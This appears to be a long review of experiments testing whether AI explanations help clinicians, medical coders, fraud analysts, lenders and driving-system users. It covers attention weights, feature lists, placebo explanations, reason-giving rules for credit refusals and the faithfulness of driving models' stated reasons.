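A radiologist can look at the spot a heatmap marks on a scan and judge whether there is a tumour. A doctor who sees that a model gave a high weight to a patient's albumin, a blood protein, can confirm that the level is low, but can't tell from this whether the patient is likely to die within a year. Treatment advice is even harder to check. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that the best doses for an individual patient remain unknown. The results of a treatment may also take months to appear, and nobody learns what a different treatment would have done for that patient.

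### Substitutes for a known answer

Researchers can test treatment advice against the judgment of a panel of experts. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) had five specialists rate 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, with 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. Each drug's score was its most common rating. When 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose drugs for these patients unaided, they averaged 0.357. Either they often chose badly, or the panel gave low ratings to drugs that other competent doctors would defend. A panel may also favour a model that learned from the decisions of similar experts.

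Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but a sound judgement can still turn out wrong. If dialysis patients have a 30% risk of dying within a year, a doctor who calls death unlikely for each of them will be wrong for about three in ten. Outcomes are even less useful for comparing treatments, because each patient's outcome is known only for the treatment they received.

Evaluators can use guidelines to identify clear mistakes, such as prescribing the antidepressant venlafaxine to one of the invented patients, who had heart disease caused by high blood pressure. But guidelines rarely specify a dose for the next hour, and a doctor who departed from them for a good reason would lose marks.

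### An attention display for kidney patients and pregnant women

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a program that predicts risk from a patient's successive visits. Thirteen nephrology staff estimated whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and three obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Each participant judged five cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the record. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary.

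AICare shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a list of measurements with importance scores, a summary written by a language model, and charts comparing the patient with others. To produce the importance scores, the model encodes the patient's history and weighs each measurement using self-attention, so the same blood test can matter more at one visit than at another. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as the measurement's contribution to the prediction, but an attention weight does not necessarily measure that contribution.

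Accuracy results cover 8 participants, time results cover 12, and workload results cover all 16. Workload is the average NASA-TLX score, where lower is better.

| Measure and group | Without AICare | With AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements** | | | |
| All (8) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Senior (5) | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.25 |
| Junior (3) | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.58 |
| **Seconds per case** | | | |
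| All (12) | 113 | 118 | 0.77 |
| Senior (9) | 114 | 132 | 0.26 |
| Junior (3) | 111 | 75 | 0.13 |
| **Workload, 0 to 100** | | | |
| All (16) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Senior (9) | 44.4 | 38.4 | 0.31 |
| Junior (7) | 51.5 | 45.7 | 0.028 |

The ten-point gain in accuracy is a rise from 25 to 29 correct judgements out of 40. The model alone was right on 80% of these cases. Zhu and colleagues list five deaths among the ten patients, but the error rates they give for the model are possible only if three died, so these figures are uncertain.

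The clearest result is the drop in workload. Zhu and colleagues say it was most pronounced among juniors, but average workload fell by about six points in both groups.

The differences by experience are also weak evidence because few of the participants were beginners. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but only one of the eight participants in the accuracy results had that little. The other two "juniors" were probably nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience. The junior times come from the same three people, so the study can't show that AICare speeds up beginners or makes them less accurate.

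Participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 (p = 0.018), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In interviews, they said they judged the display by whether it fitted what they knew. One chief physician distrusted AICare when it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where she thought it made no sense. Another doctor said that its emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had broadened her thinking. Neither could tell from the display whether the unexpected emphasis reflected a real clinical pattern or a model error.

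Nobody in the study saw the predicted risk on its own, so the lower workload could have come from the risk curve, the charts or the written summary, and might have been the same without the attention scores.

### Insulin doses with sound and faulty explanations

An experiment on insulin dosing did include a step in which clinicians saw the prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians the records of 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Four of the clinicians had one to three years' experience and four had more. All eight first chose doses unaided. At least a week later they saw the same cases with a model's recommended dose, and after at least another week they saw the cases with both the recommended dose and the main reasons for it. The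 researchers did not tell them that the cases were repeats. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

On average, the clinicians' insulin doses differed from the panel's by 1.14 units at first, 1.01 units after they saw the recommendation, and 0.89 units after they also saw the explanation. The total decrease was statistically significant, but neither individual decrease was. He et al. conclude that the recommendation alone contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. But the two decreases were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.12 units. All the clinicians also took the steps in the same order, so the second decrease may partly reflect a third look at the case.

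Accuracy improved significantly among the junior clinicians but not the senior ones. Confidence rose in both groups, from an average of 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

He and colleagues derived the reasons from an extension of Shapley values that also credits pairs of features, not from attention weights. Doctors then helped them add constraints to rule out reasons that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and the blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original method counted this combination as a reason to lower the dose, while the revised method counted it as a reason to raise it.

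These changes increased the share of reasons that specialists judged fully correct from 52.5% to 74.3%. However, they altered only the explanation, not the model that recommended the dose. If the model really had misread the rise in blood sugar, the revised explanation would hide a fault that the original would have revealed. A developer who edits explanations this way should run removal tests on the edited version.

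In a further test on ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the model's explanations with faulty ones but kept its recommended dose. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that no combination made sense by accident. The researchers then scored the benefit to each clinician by combining changes in accuracy and confidence. With faulty explanations, the benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians.

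The clinicians evidently paid some attention to the explanations, since people who ignored them would have done about as well with the faulty ones. The harm suggests that the juniors did not read critically enough, because careful readers could have dismissed the nonsense and still used the recommended dose. However, the combined score makes this uncertain. A clinician who noticed the nonsense and became less confident could score worse without choosing a worse dose. Another might have recognised a bad explanation and wrongly rejected a good dose because of it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to report the dose errors separately and ask the clinicians what they had noticed.

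### Prescribing in intensive care

Researchers can measure how far advice changes a prescription without deciding which dose is right. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The doctors saw the patient's record alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with five important features. Each doctor worked under all four conditions with different patients.

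The AI's recommendation shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour compared with the patient record alone. When the recommendation was shown with features, the average shift was 85 millilitres per hour. For the vasopressor, the average shift was the same with and without the features. Doctors who found the explanation more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

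The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of the group, which could help a doctor understand the grouping but gave no reason for the dose. An unchanged average shift doesn't rule out a benefit, because an explanation could lead doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less.

A later experiment included plainly bad advice. Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen showing invented AI recommendations. Each doctor treated six patients, and for two of them the screen recommended dangerously high or low doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure, unlike the 29%, also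 counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports how often doctors looked at a screen showing an AI's recommended dose and four explanations: the expected advantage over other doses, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important features and three influential cases from the training data. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Most of the additional looks were at the recommended dose. The doctors looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm.

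Doctors apparently recognised most of the dangerous doses without studying the explanations more closely. But this would have helped them little, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether doctors would notice an explanation that exposed a bad recommendation. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and doctors may need more help with advice that is only slightly wrong.

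### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs and colleagues included a placebo explanation in their antidepressant experiment. Each clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with a good recommendation and four with a bad one. The recommendations came with no explanation, with a statement that they were based on diagnosis codes (the placebo), with four features from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

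The next table gives average scores on the panel's scale. Clinicians without advice scored 0.357. The last column combines the results for good and bad recommendations, weighted two to one as in the experiment.

| Explanation | Good advice | Bad advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

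No version improved much on unaided decisions. The score was lowest when bad advice came with a list of features, the explanation closest to an attention display. This was the only explanation condition that differed significantly from having no advice. However, bad advice without an explanation had already lowered the score to 0.298, and the further drop to 0.262 could be due to chance.

Prescribing rules did best when the advice was bad, perhaps because a clinician can check a rule against the patient. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument about explanations that make checking easy, but the differences between explanations were again not significant.

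The experiment is also a weak test of explanations for people who rely on a model, because few of these clinicians did. Those with no knowledge of machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

### Highlighted evidence in medical coding

Medical coders read patients' notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for payments and statistics. Their work is well suited to testing highlighted text as an explanation because one sentence, such as "ultrasound confirmed gallstones", may be enough to justify a code, and researchers can easily measure coders' time and accuracy. Many coding models also learn separate attention weights for each code, so developers can highlight different words for each suggested code.

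The best-designed trial tested suggested codes but did not separately measure the effect of the evidence for them. In *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024) had 15 coders process ten long notes and ten short ones. Each coder used a tool that suggested five to seven codes at a time for one set and coded the other set without it. The tool reduced the median time by 123 seconds, or 46%, on long notes but saved no time on short ones. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but neither increase was significant.

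The analysis treated 150 long notes as independent although only 15 people coded them, so the time saving is less certain than the reported confidence interval of 81 to 164 seconds suggests. Chomutare and colleagues also describe a Taiwanese study that found the opposite pattern: a coding tool improved accuracy but did not really save time.

*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the evidence itself. Two novice and two intermediate coders worked on 100 Chinese patient records in three ways, with three weeks between rounds: unaided, with codes suggested by an older model, and with codes and supporting sentences from the new system. Two coders with more experience supplied the correct answers.

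With the new system, novices were 8.7 points more accurate than when unaided and 6.7 points more accurate than with the older model's codes. Intermediate coders gained about 3.3 points over both alternatives. But the new system also suggested better codes, and was right 74.3% of the time in a separate test without people, compared with 68.5% for the older model. That difference could account for most of the novices' 6.7-point gain.

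The results for speed are more encouraging. You et al. report that intermediate coders worked 37% faster with the new system than unaided, and 33% faster than with the older model's codes, so the older codes had saved them little time. The supporting sentences may explain the improvement, but better codes could also have saved time, and each group had only two people.

The system finds these sentences by searching the record for relevant passages, not by using attention weights. It then judges each candidate code from those passages alone, so a coder sees the text that the final model used, which an attention heatmap over a whole record cannot guarantee.

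Intermediate coders judged that almost half of the sets of sentences fully supported the code and that only 3.84% gave no usable support. You et al. expect coders to save time by not reading the whole record when the support is complete, but those coders could miss contrary evidence, such as a later note ruling out pneumonia that an earlier sentence recorded as suspected.

Researchers more often compare highlights with human judgements. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) examines how well the passages that coding models select match evidence marked by people. But people may not mark all the relevant evidence. The professional coders who annotated the hospital notes in *MDACE* (2023), for example, had learned to find enough evidence for a code, not all of it. A model that highlights a different but equally good sentence may therefore score lower.

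High agreement can also result from selection. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), people judged 96.8% of 4,645 passages to be plausible evidence, but a language model had already removed passages it classified as implausible. The software had found no evidence for 20.6% of the codes in the original hospital data.

A hospital could test highlights by giving all its coders the same suggested codes and showing the highlights for a random half of the notes. The hospital should include some wrong codes that a sentence in the note seems to support, as in the suspected pneumonia example, and count how often coders accept them.

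### Attention weights over patient records

Only AICare's explanations came from attention in these experiments, and its study could not separate their effect from that of the prediction. Most of the published support for attention over patient records comes from case studies like RETAIN's, in which the model emphasised heart conditions in a patient at risk of heart failure. Such examples are easy to find because much of what a hospital records about a heart patient has a known link to heart disease. Many rankings of these entries would look sensible to a cardiologist, including the different rankings a model can produce after retraining.

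The results for other lists of features give little reason to expect that attention weights will improve decisions. Such lists did not increase the influence of advice on intensive-care doctors, and they did not clearly improve the choice of antidepressants. The insulin explanations may have helped, but doctors had revised the method that produced them. None of the 32 clinicians in the survey described earlier ranked attention highlights first, so clinicians don't seem to favour them either.

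AICare's developers could test its attention scores by showing clinicians the risk curve and the patient's measurements in every case, but the scores in only half. They should also include a version that lists the most abnormal test results without using the model. If clinicians did as well with that list as with the scores, the hospital could highlight abnormal results without presenting attention scores as reasons for the prediction.

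## Testing explanations in fraud review, lending and forecasting

Many financial decisions are easier to score than treatment decisions because their results are known and can be measured in money. A cardholder disputes a fraudulent purchase, a borrower repays or defaults, and a sales forecast turns out too high or too low. The most direct evidence on explanations in finance comes from two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts, although neither experiment displayed attention weights.

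### Users and displays

Fraud analysts approve or decline purchases that a model flags as suspicious, often in about a minute each. Loan officers decide whether to lend, but never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Forecasters adjust a model's forecast before the business orders stock. Auditors search company filings for statements that need checking. Model-risk staff decide whether a bank may use a model, so the planted-fault tests described earlier suit them better than a test of individual decisions.

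Attention displays exist for several of these users. Forecasters can see the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights over variables and past dates. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data such as loan application records, works in several steps, each with its own mask of feature weights. The weights in a mask sum to 1, and individual weights are often exactly 0. Hierarchical attention models assign weights to the words in each sentence of a filing and then to the sentences, so software can highlight both.

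The experiments below tested displays other than attention weights, mainly lists of features marked as raising or lowering the risk. Attention weights don't show the direction of a feature's effect, so if these more informative lists don't help, there is little reason to expect attention weights to help more.

A company testing an attention display on its forecasters should compare the errors in their adjusted forecasts. It should spread the test over many weeks, because one unexpected event can throw off every forecast for that week.

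### The first experiment with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used real payments to an online retailer. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, had scored each payment's fraud risk. Three analysts reviewed 1,300 payments with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, they saw only the transaction data, and for the next 200 they also saw the score. For the last 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is designed for decision trees.

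Every explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it, so the three methods looked alike on screen. In the next table, false alarms are the share of legitimate payments that the analysts declined.

| Display | Accuracy | Frauds caught | False alarms | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
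| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but reduced their accuracy to barely better than a coin toss. Jesus and colleagues count this fall as significant at the 10% level (p = 0.08). They suggest that the score misled the analysts because all these payments were close to the model's decision threshold, where its predictions were least certain.

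Each explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Taken together, the three explanations added 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 15 if the decisions were independent. The benefit could therefore be large enough to be useful, but everyone worked with the data first, the score second and the explanations last, so practice could have produced some of the gain.

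The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, and they were also slowest when using it. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features. Its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, so that feature did little to distinguish one payment from another. TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its explanations.

### A repeat closer to normal work

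Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, returned to the same retailer and the same three analysts. The retailer's system scores payments from 0 to 1,000, approves those below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review most of the rest. As in their normal work, about 15% of the payments they reviewed in this experiment were fraudulent, and they could now escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague.

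There were seven arms of 500 payments each. Two were placebos, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{wrongly declined}}+3\,V_{\text{missed fraud}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

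Each V is the total dollar value of the payments in that group. A legitimate purchase counts as four times its value, once for the sale and three times for the customer's later business. Declining it loses, on average, half of the sale and a tenth of the later business, or 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the purchase's value. A missed fraud costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraud. An escalated payment counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

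| Display | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
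| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) and saved 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them through fewer escalations. Revenue hardly changed, because the analysts raised fewer false alarms but missed about as many frauds, and missed frauds cost more than false alarms.

None of the explanations significantly improved any measure compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore the explanations over time. In interviews, one analyst described skipping explanations that made no sense, while another checked them carefully.

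The accuracy column is a poor measure of performance here. Approving every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than in any arm, but would have lost about 13% of revenue if all payments had the same value.

The fall in frauds caught deserves more attention than it received. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and an average of 39% with the three real explanations. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 3. The experiment found no benefit and could not rule out serious harm. But the analysts also caught fewer frauds with the placebos, which suggests that any harm came from having something extra to read, or from the order of the arms, rather than from the content of the real explanations.

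The analysts were still more confident when they saw explanations. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the display with the highest loss of revenue. They gave the placebos low ratings, so they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but their decisions were about equally good with either.

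### Which design changes mattered

In both experiments, adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve accuracy. The results differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that their conclusions differ drastically from those of the first experiment, but they wrongly describe it as having found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

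The researchers changed several things at once in the second experiment, so its results can't show which change was responsible. The next table gives a partial answer by recalculating the first experiment's results as if 15% of payments had been fraudulent. It assumes that the analysts would still have caught the same share of frauds and raised the same share of false alarms, and that all payments had equal value.

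| Display in the first experiment | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Revenue lost at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

Jesus and colleagues' most prominent result, that analysts decided best with the data alone, clearly depended on the artificial fraud rate. At a realistic rate, analysts were more accurate with any of the three explanations than with the data alone. When costs are counted, analysts did about equally well with the data alone, LIME and SHAP.

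Neither correction removes the apparent advantage of explanations over the score alone. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment mainly because the analysts did much better with the score alone, catching 49% of frauds instead of 25%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual mix of payments may have confused the analysts in the first experiment. The analysts also had more experience by the second experiment and could escalate doubtful cases, and the first result came from only 200 payments.

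### What a few seconds are worth

If an explanation saves 20 seconds on each of 1,000 alerts, it frees 5.6 hours, worth $222 at $40 an hour. Missing one more fraud of $500 would cost more than that, even without the further costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues include.

If 150 of the 1,000 alerts are fraudulent, the company loses money once the share of frauds caught falls by more than 0.3 percentage points. An experiment would need more than 400,000 frauds in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small from a starting catch rate of 50%. No ordinary trial could include that many, so a manager who adopts an explanation because it is faster accepts some risk to fraud detection. By the same calculation, a slower explanation that helped analysts catch one extra $500 fraud per 1,000 alerts would pay for up to 45 more seconds on every alert.

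Wrongly declined purchases belong in the calculation too. In the second experiment, analysts using LIME caught 38.7% of frauds instead of 49.3%, and false alarms fell from 12% to 8%. Among 1,000 payments of $500 each, they would miss about 16 more frauds and wrongly decline 34 fewer purchases. At the experiment's costs, the additional missed frauds would cost the company about $24,000, and the reduction in declined purchases would save it about $14,000. Both differences in rates may be due to chance, but either amount is far larger than the value of the analysts' time.

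### Lending and share trading

Research on lending decisions has used less specialised participants. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. They compared decisions made without AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction explained by similar cases, features, rules or counterfactuals (changes that would lead the AI to give a different answer).

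Feature-based explanations, the type closest to attention weights, did not make people more accurate than the other conditions did. Counterfactuals raised overall accuracy, though participants found them harder to understand. In one place, Cau and Spano say only that counterfactuals "potentially" raised accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals followed it more and found the task less demanding. A lender would also want to know how often these people followed the AI when it was wrong.

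Participants also followed the AI more when its displayed confidence was high, even though they ranked information about the AI, including its confidence, as the least important part of the screen, behind the loan details and the explanation.

Cau and Spano also measured Need for Cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Some earlier studies of food choices and music recommendations had found that people with high and low scores responded differently to AI assistance. In the loan experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort, so its results give lenders no reason to choose explanations based on this trait.

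In a 2023 stock-trading experiment, Cau and colleagues combined AI confidence with different styles of explanation. According to Cau and Spano's summary, when the AI was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more often if the explanation used examples than if it used features or rules. A trading firm should therefore separately examine cases where the AI was confident but wrong, because examples that help people accept good advice may also make a bad trade look familiar.

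Professional lenders may react differently from the participants in these experiments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested a chat assistant that explains loan predictions, chose loan approval as its task partly because most laypeople are familiar with it. Its participants judged each application from 11 features and could change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. A loan officer has to follow the bank's lending policy and answer for bad loans. A bank could test its own staff on past loans, but it would know only whether accepted borrowers repaid, so the test would miss good applicants whom the bank had wrongly refused.

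### Legal duties to give reasons

A lender may have to explain a refusal even if explanations don't help its loan officers. For this use, the test is whether the stated reasons actually led to the refusal.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the credit notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose every principal reason for a refusal. These reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful. In the notes to its sample forms, the CFPB adds that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if the lender used a different factor.

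According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that applied these rules to AI on May 12, 2025, one from 2022 on complex algorithms and one from 2023 on checklists of reasons. The duty to give reasons for a refusal remains because it comes from the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, including the removal of the "effects test" for discrimination, but none concerns those reasons.

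A 2025 EU ruling strengthened applicants' rights under data protection law. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough to meet this duty, but telling the applicant how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

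The European Union's new consumer credit rules, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), add a more specific right. A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and request a review. The rules apply from November 20, 2026, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reports that implementation varies between countries. Spain, for example, missed the implementation deadline, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

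Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most systems on a high-risk list that includes credit scoring of individuals. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that the list leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud.

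The main obligations for these high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is less clear whether the delay extends to Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the delayed chapter's definition of high risk. Lenders still have to comply with data protection law and the consumer credit rules.

### Why an attention weight can give the wrong reason

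A loan officer may find a display of attention weights sensible even when the top factor was not a reason for the refusal. In the invented example below, a model multiplies each factor's value by its attention weight, adds these contributions, and refuses applicants who score below 0. The last column gives the average contribution among applicants who narrowly passed.

| Factor | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Average contribution |
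|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 | 2 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Loan size | 0.30 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 0.10 | −15 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

The applicant scores −0.6, and the model refuses the loan. Income raised this applicant's score by more than average, but it has the largest attention weight, so an officer could easily accept it as the reason for the refusal. The CFPB's commentary permits lenders to identify the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below those who just passed. By that method, the principal reason is missed payments, which have the smallest attention weight. A notice would be inaccurate if it gave income as the main reason, and incomplete if it left out missed payments.

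A lender can check a proposed reason by changing that factor and running the model again. In the example, giving the applicant an average contribution for missed payments would raise the score to +0.7, enough for approval, while an average contribution for income would lower it to −1.0. In a real attention model, the weights may change too, so the lender should rerun the whole model instead of adjusting one row. Rerunning it also produces the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested giving applicants.

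If a model's score falls between approval and refusal and a loan officer then refuses the application, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from both the score and the officer's review. Attention weights cannot show the officer's reasons, so the lender has to record them when the officer decides.

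## Testing explanations in driving and other autonomous systems

A driver whose car is heading for a pedestrian has only seconds to act, while a lender has time to rerun its model before it sends a refusal. A driverless taxi has no driver, so explanations can help only its passengers, its remote staff, and the engineers and investigators who look for faults. These groups make different decisions, so each needs a different test.

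| User | Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | When to take over | Takeover time, time to collision, lane deviation, missed hazards, needless takeovers |
| Passenger | Whether to ride, or ask the car to stop | Understanding, justified and needless requests to stop |
| Remote operator | Whether to approve the car's plan | Unsafe plans approved, safe plans refused, waiting time |
| Engineer or investigator | What to repair, or what caused a crash | Faults found, false leads, hours spent |

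### Filtering attention maps

Kim and Canny filter their steering network's attention map by blanking out each highlighted region and keeping only those whose removal makes the steering prediction worse. Adding attention did not make the network steer noticeably worse. On the Comma.ai driving data, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees without it.

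The filter can still mislead an engineer. It tests one region at a time, so if the network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, blanking out one of them may change nothing, and the filter could remove both. It could also hide a region that makes the steering worse, such as a shadow. If the filter keeps only regions whose removal worsens the predictions, it will drop the shadow, although the engineer needs to see it. Recording any change in steering, for better or worse, would solve this second problem.

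A driver may need a different attention map from an investigator. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and another car parked on the shoulder. The paper calls the light active, because removing it would change what the car does now. The pedestrian is dormant, because the car would react if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is a distractor. A perfect causal filter would keep the light on the map and remove the pedestrian. That suits an investigator asking why the car kept going, but a driver watching for danger needs to see the pedestrian.

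### Written explanations tied to attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, added a second network that produces sentences such as "because the light is red". They trained it on 77 hours of dashcam video, which people had annotated from the point of view of a driving instructor. One version of the text network used the controller's attention map directly. Another had its own map, with a penalty in training for departing from the controller's:

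$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\right)$$

Here αᶜ is the controller's weight on region i at time t, αʲ is the text network's weight on the same region, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two maps are identical.

Three judges rated the explanations for 250 video clips. At least two of them accepted the explanation for 66.0% of clips with the penalty, 62.4% with the shared map, and 64.0% when nothing tied the text to the controller's attention. The penalty beat the version without any such tie by only five clips, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

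Even a clear advantage would have shown only that the explanations were plausible, because the judges could not see what the controller had used to make its decisions. The training sentences also came from onlookers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect true explanations of a controller's decisions.

The best-rated text came from a system whose controller was trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. This training raised the average error in predicted acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

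### Models that give reasons for their driving

Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which generate text about the scene and then a path for the car. The text might give a stopped truck as the reason for moving to the right. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on such reasons. They edited the text, kept the camera images the same and measured how far the path moved. Since even a harmless rewording can shift the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

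$$\Delta_T(s)=d_T(s)-d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

Here, d is the average distance between the new and original paths in scene s, and T is the edit. The next table gives the results in metres for two of the edits. For scale, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
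| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

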